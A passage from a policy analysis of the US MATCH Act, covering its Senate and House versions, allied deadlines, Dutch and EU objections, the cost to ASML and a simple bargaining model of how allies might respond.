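Officials also list the factories. The Senate text names five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, while the House text relies mainly on general definitions and an earlier law. Both texts cover Chinese toolmakers and largely exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China.

From the day the bill becomes law, American officials have to ask each supplier country to keep the listed equipment out of China altogether, to stop nearly all other equipment and parts from reaching the listed factories, and to require licences for servicing there. An ally can use different rules if they have "the same practical effect".

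Congress would hear about these talks while they were still under way. The House text requires a written report, after 120 days, on the status of negotiations, any agreements, the incentives that might help and the countries that have not acted. The general reporting rules in force since 2023 apply only once governments have a final text. A Dutch official who made a tentative offer on day 100 would have to assume that two congressional committees might read about it by day 120. The House text allows a classified annex to the report on equipment but has no such provision for the report on the talks.

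The Senate text requires officials to certify each ally's position separately at the deadline. If an ally has not acted, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm American security. The House text has a heading about exhausting diplomacy but doesn't require officials to certify either point. It requires them to certify that every ally has acted or to give Congress a list of those that haven't.

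The Commerce Department must then extend American controls to the holdouts' machines. It could claim jurisdiction over a machine directly, restrict the American parts inside it, or remove the exemptions that allies now have. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the threat is credible in principle because ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines all depend on some American technology. The United States could fine a company that disobeyed, seize its assets or cut it off from that technology. Under the House text, BIS would also write to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties, so Washington would be giving orders to ASML without going through the Dutch government.

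Read literally, the House text also requires an American licence for all servicing at the listed factories if any country is on the list of holdouts, even when the engineers come from an ally that has cooperated.

An ally that acts after the deadline can't be sure of relief, because both texts say only that officials "may" lift the American controls. If officials lift them and the ally later weakens its own controls, they must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding out. The House text counts a change in "licensing administration policies or practices" as weakening. The Dutch could therefore lose their exemption by approving more licences under an unchanged rule, a breach that outsiders can't see.

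| | Senate bill | House committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Account of the talks to Congress | Briefing after 90 days | Written report after 120 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 more days | 60 more days |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence, with no clear policy of refusal |
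| Expiry | None | Five years |

### The defence bill and the deadline

The sponsors attached the MATCH Act to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By November, the Senate's defence bill contained the act and two bills on AI chips. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

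On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three bills in the final package. Eastland's Bloomberg story, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cited unnamed sources who said that the bills had barely changed and that Congress might release the package within days. Under one change, allied companies would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban.

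As of 5 December, Congress had not published the final text, so the deadline was still uncertain. The Senate's defence bill had kept a deadline of 150 days, with up to 90 more, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in Amuse on X, a partisan newsletter that opposes the measure. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Politico, also gave 150 days for the latest version.

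Either deadline would be tight. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 took effect 217 and 177 days after the January deal, but the countdown to the MATCH Act's deadline would start before any deal was reached. Measured from 7 October 2022, when Washington published its own controls, the Dutch rules took 329 days and the Japanese rules 289. Neither country would have met the Senate's deadline, even with the full waiver. With a waiver, Japan would have met the House's deadline, but the Netherlands would have missed it by a month.

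A government can move faster if it copies the American text. The Dutch did this for parts of their lithography rule in September 2024, a day after Washington updated its own, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. But the two governments had already had 11 months to work out which of them would license those machines.

### The case for a deadline

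The United States used to adopt a control first and give allies time to follow. ChinaTalk reports that Congress now thinks this grace period is over. The record on servicing supports that view. American officials travelled to The Hague about servicing in April 2024, but ASML was apparently still servicing machines in China in November 2026.

Those machines matter more than they did in 2022. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and probably have over 300 of them running. They have used this equipment to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

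The sponsors also want American and allied firms to face the same restrictions. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, quotes a supporter who promises "fairness for American companies". The unfairness is real where Dutch or Japanese firms can supply a factory that American firms can't, but it is easy to exaggerate, since Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

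The House text strongly protects American firms by stating that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls alone when the allies' controls would have less effect. It offers much less reassurance to the allies, who wanted proof in 2022 that Washington would share the cost.

The sponsors also present the deadline as helping diplomacy. The Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* lists it as "leverage for diplomatic negotiations". The Senate text adds that an agreement, including "positive incentives", is the best and most sustainable route. Neither text provides money for incentives.

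### The Dutch, European and industry objections

The Dutch object first to others deciding their export rules. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its laws and would not accept the bill's reach outside the United States, according to Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He had broad support in the chamber. The Dutch government prefers to decide on exports case by case and to cooperate voluntarily with other governments, IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported.

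Sjoerdsma also complained that the United States was applying a double standard by restricting its allies' machines while letting very advanced AI chips go to China. This was a fair criticism of American policy in 2026, but it will be weaker if the whole package passes, because one of the other two bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Estimates of the cost to ASML vary because they measure different things. Servicing in China brings in about $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year by the usual estimate, while all of ASML's Chinese sales could be worth up to $9 billion. JPMorgan expected the proposed controls to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. A cut of that size would have been almost €5 billion in 2025, far more than servicing earns, so he presumably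 included machines that Chinese customers would stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

Supporters and critics of the bill agree that China wants to build its own chipmaking tools, but disagree about whether a ban would slow this down or speed it up. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Critics expect a ban to speed this up, because Chinese engineers who lose ASML's help would take the machines apart and copy them.

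The bill's sponsors and critics may be thinking of different periods. IO+ reported that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. That would hurt China's AI chip production when the sponsors care about it most. Building a competitive lithography machine takes much longer, but the money now going to ASML would help pay for the attempt. Existing controls have already given China most of its motive to try, so the bill would probably add less than the critics suggest.

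It is unclear whether China would retaliate against the Netherlands. IO+ expected that China might restrict more raw materials, and noted that foreign companies could face heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese rules by obeying American ones. But Sjoerdsma told parliament that nothing in his talks with Chinese ministers suggested they would act against the Netherlands if the bill passed, and that they understood the decision was Washington's.

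If that is right, coercion offers the Dutch protection that a quiet deal does not. Estevez suggested in 2022 that some allies liked the United States to be "the bad guy", and a public American law would be strong evidence that The Hague had no choice. The protection would be weaker if the Dutch met the deadline by adopting their own rule.

### What the allies did

In June, Sjoerdsma raised his objections in Washington with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and with lawmakers (Sterling and Alper, in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). Most European governments did little for several months. According to Digi24, they assumed that President Trump, who was willing to trade chip restrictions for other things, would keep the bill from passing.

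This was a bad guess. The administration gave Congress technical advice on the bill without endorsing it. A senior European official said that when Brussels complained, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it. Then, in November, a scandal broke over Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore company under investigation for export violations, and Sjoerdsma thought the scandal had turned opinion in Washington. He said the government would try to separate the MATCH Act from the defence bill, because the defence bill was very unlikely to fail.

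On 30 November the Dutch raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that relied on Politico. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML's optics and lasers. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said publicly that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Privately, he reportedly urged the ministers to keep their objections quiet to avoid provoking Washington.

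The Dutch did the opposite. On 3 December Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML* reported that the lower house had taken the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the law would replace partnership with coercion. The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a letter from the cabinet too, and called the bill extremely unwise and unnecessary. American chipmakers also depend on ASML's machines, and when asked whether the Netherlands might use this as leverage, Jetten would not say but ruled nothing out (Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*).

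Japan was much less visible, although its government was also worried and Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron would all face restrictions. The Japanese side apparently hoped that lobbying would persuade Congress to drop some of the broadest provisions. As in 2023, it seems to have kept its part of the argument out of the newspapers.

None of this had changed the position of Pete Ricketts, the main Senate sponsor, by early December. When Politico asked whether he would accept milder terms to protect European industry, he answered "no". Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sjoerdsma expected the vote at about the same time, so Congress might already have passed the bill when the two leaders discussed it.

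### Whether a threat helps the negotiators

A public deadline makes an American warning more credible than the private warnings of 2022, because under the MATCH Act the Commerce Department "shall" act. American negotiators could also truthfully say that the decision was not theirs, and the White House has already said something similar.

Washington threatens to restrict the machines itself if an ally refuses to. The ally loses the sales either way, but if it refuses, it also loses control of the licences. Refusing is therefore only slightly worse than complying, which gives the ally a reason to gamble that Washington won't carry out the threat.

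Some invented numbers show how much this matters. An ally would lose 10 in sales whether it adopts the controls itself or Washington enforces them. If it adopts them, it also expects to lose 1 through Chinese retaliation and 1 through embarrassment at home, for a total of 12. If it refuses and Washington enforces them, it also loses its licensing authority, which it values at 4, for a total of 14. It loses nothing if it refuses and Washington doesn't enforce them. The ally should therefore align only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 12/14, or about 86%.

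| | Cost of aligning | Chance of enforcement above which the ally aligns |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 86% |
| A public quarrel raises the embarrassment from 1 to 3 | 14 | It never gains by aligning |
| Washington adds an incentive worth 3 | 9 | 64% |
| Washington accepts a milder control that costs 6 in sales | 8 | 57% |

The bill helps by making enforcement more likely, but it has also caused a public dispute, which makes it harder to give in. Dutch ministers have told voters that there is a limit to what they will accept, and parliament has put its objections in writing, so both governments now face the problem that models of public commitment describe. The bill also rules out the easiest solution, because officials can't certify an ally whose controls are less effective, and the House text forbids them to use the waiver for that purpose.

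Critics of the bill focus on this loss of flexibility. A former Commerce Department official made a similar complaint to Politico. Amuse on X argues that existing law tells the president to seek matching controls "to the extent possible", and that Congress would replace this with a test of equivalence. It cites the ASML machine that never shipped in 2019, when the United States had no legal power to stop it, as proof that private pressure is enough. But stopping one undelivered machine was far easier than ending the servicing of hundreds, and more than two years of private pressure apparently failed to end the servicing.

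The Dutch response to the American rule on the 1970i and 1980i is a better guide to what they might do. That rule was already in force when they acted, so holding out could not have saved the sales. They took over the licensing, which suggests they valued control over it more than they feared the embarrassment. They could do the same after a MATCH Act deadline passed. But then the threat would have worked only after Washington carried it out, and the Dutch would depend on American officials choosing to lift the controls.

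Negotiators would still have some room, because the officials who certify the allies also decide what counts as the same practical effect. Some people in the industry hope that Trump will apply the law gently. The change on servicing would also give negotiators something to trade. If ASML needs an American licence to repair a machine, Washington could privately promise to grant most such licences in return for a Dutch ban on new sales, which would be another of the quiet deals the law was meant to replace.

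### Whether the allies have the legal power to comply

The Dutch and Japanese national rules of 2023 contradict a claim by CSIS analysts that the two countries cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the claim were true, neither country could meet the bill's demands. The Dutch rules controlled immersion machines that the Wassenaar list did not cover, and Japan described its 23 items as a supplement to that list. In 2024 the Dutch added two older machines in the same way.

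A narrower version of the claim may be right. Those rules cover specified goods, while the bill would also have allies stop almost everything going to certain factories, including ordinary, unlisted parts. CISTEC noted in 2023 that Japan had chosen a list over the American approach of restricting particular factories. Ministers might need new legislation to change that, and parliament would be unlikely to pass it in 150 days. The phrase "same practical effect" makes compliance a little easier, since an ally could try to cover the same trade with a longer list.

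### Who would do the negotiating

The 2022–23 talks involved three governments, but the bill applies to any friendly country that makes listed equipment or components. Under the House text, officials must consider optics and lasers, so Germany would probably count as a supplier country, and others might too. American officials would have to negotiate with all of them at once while still deciding what to put on the list.

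The US government may not have enough staff to persuade allies. Officials in Washington reportedly have less contact with allied governments than they used to, so a Dutch official with a practical question about spare parts may have nobody to call. A deadline doesn't fix this and could make it worse, because officials who are short of time can meet the House version's requirements by sending Congress a list of countries that have not acted, which is much easier than persuading those countries to act. The Senate version's requirement to certify that diplomacy has failed is a better safeguard, although the same officials would be judging their own efforts.

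The Dutch are now willing to cooperate openly with Washington. In 2023 they would not name the United States in the letter announcing their export controls, but they have since joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition for securing the supply chains behind chips and AI, while opposing the MATCH Act. Pax Silica is a much easier commitment, because members publicly endorse shared aims but don't have to refuse any particular sale by a fixed date. It gives governments a place to discuss supply chains without an ultimatum, but the Dutch could remain members for years without stopping ASML from sending engineers to China.
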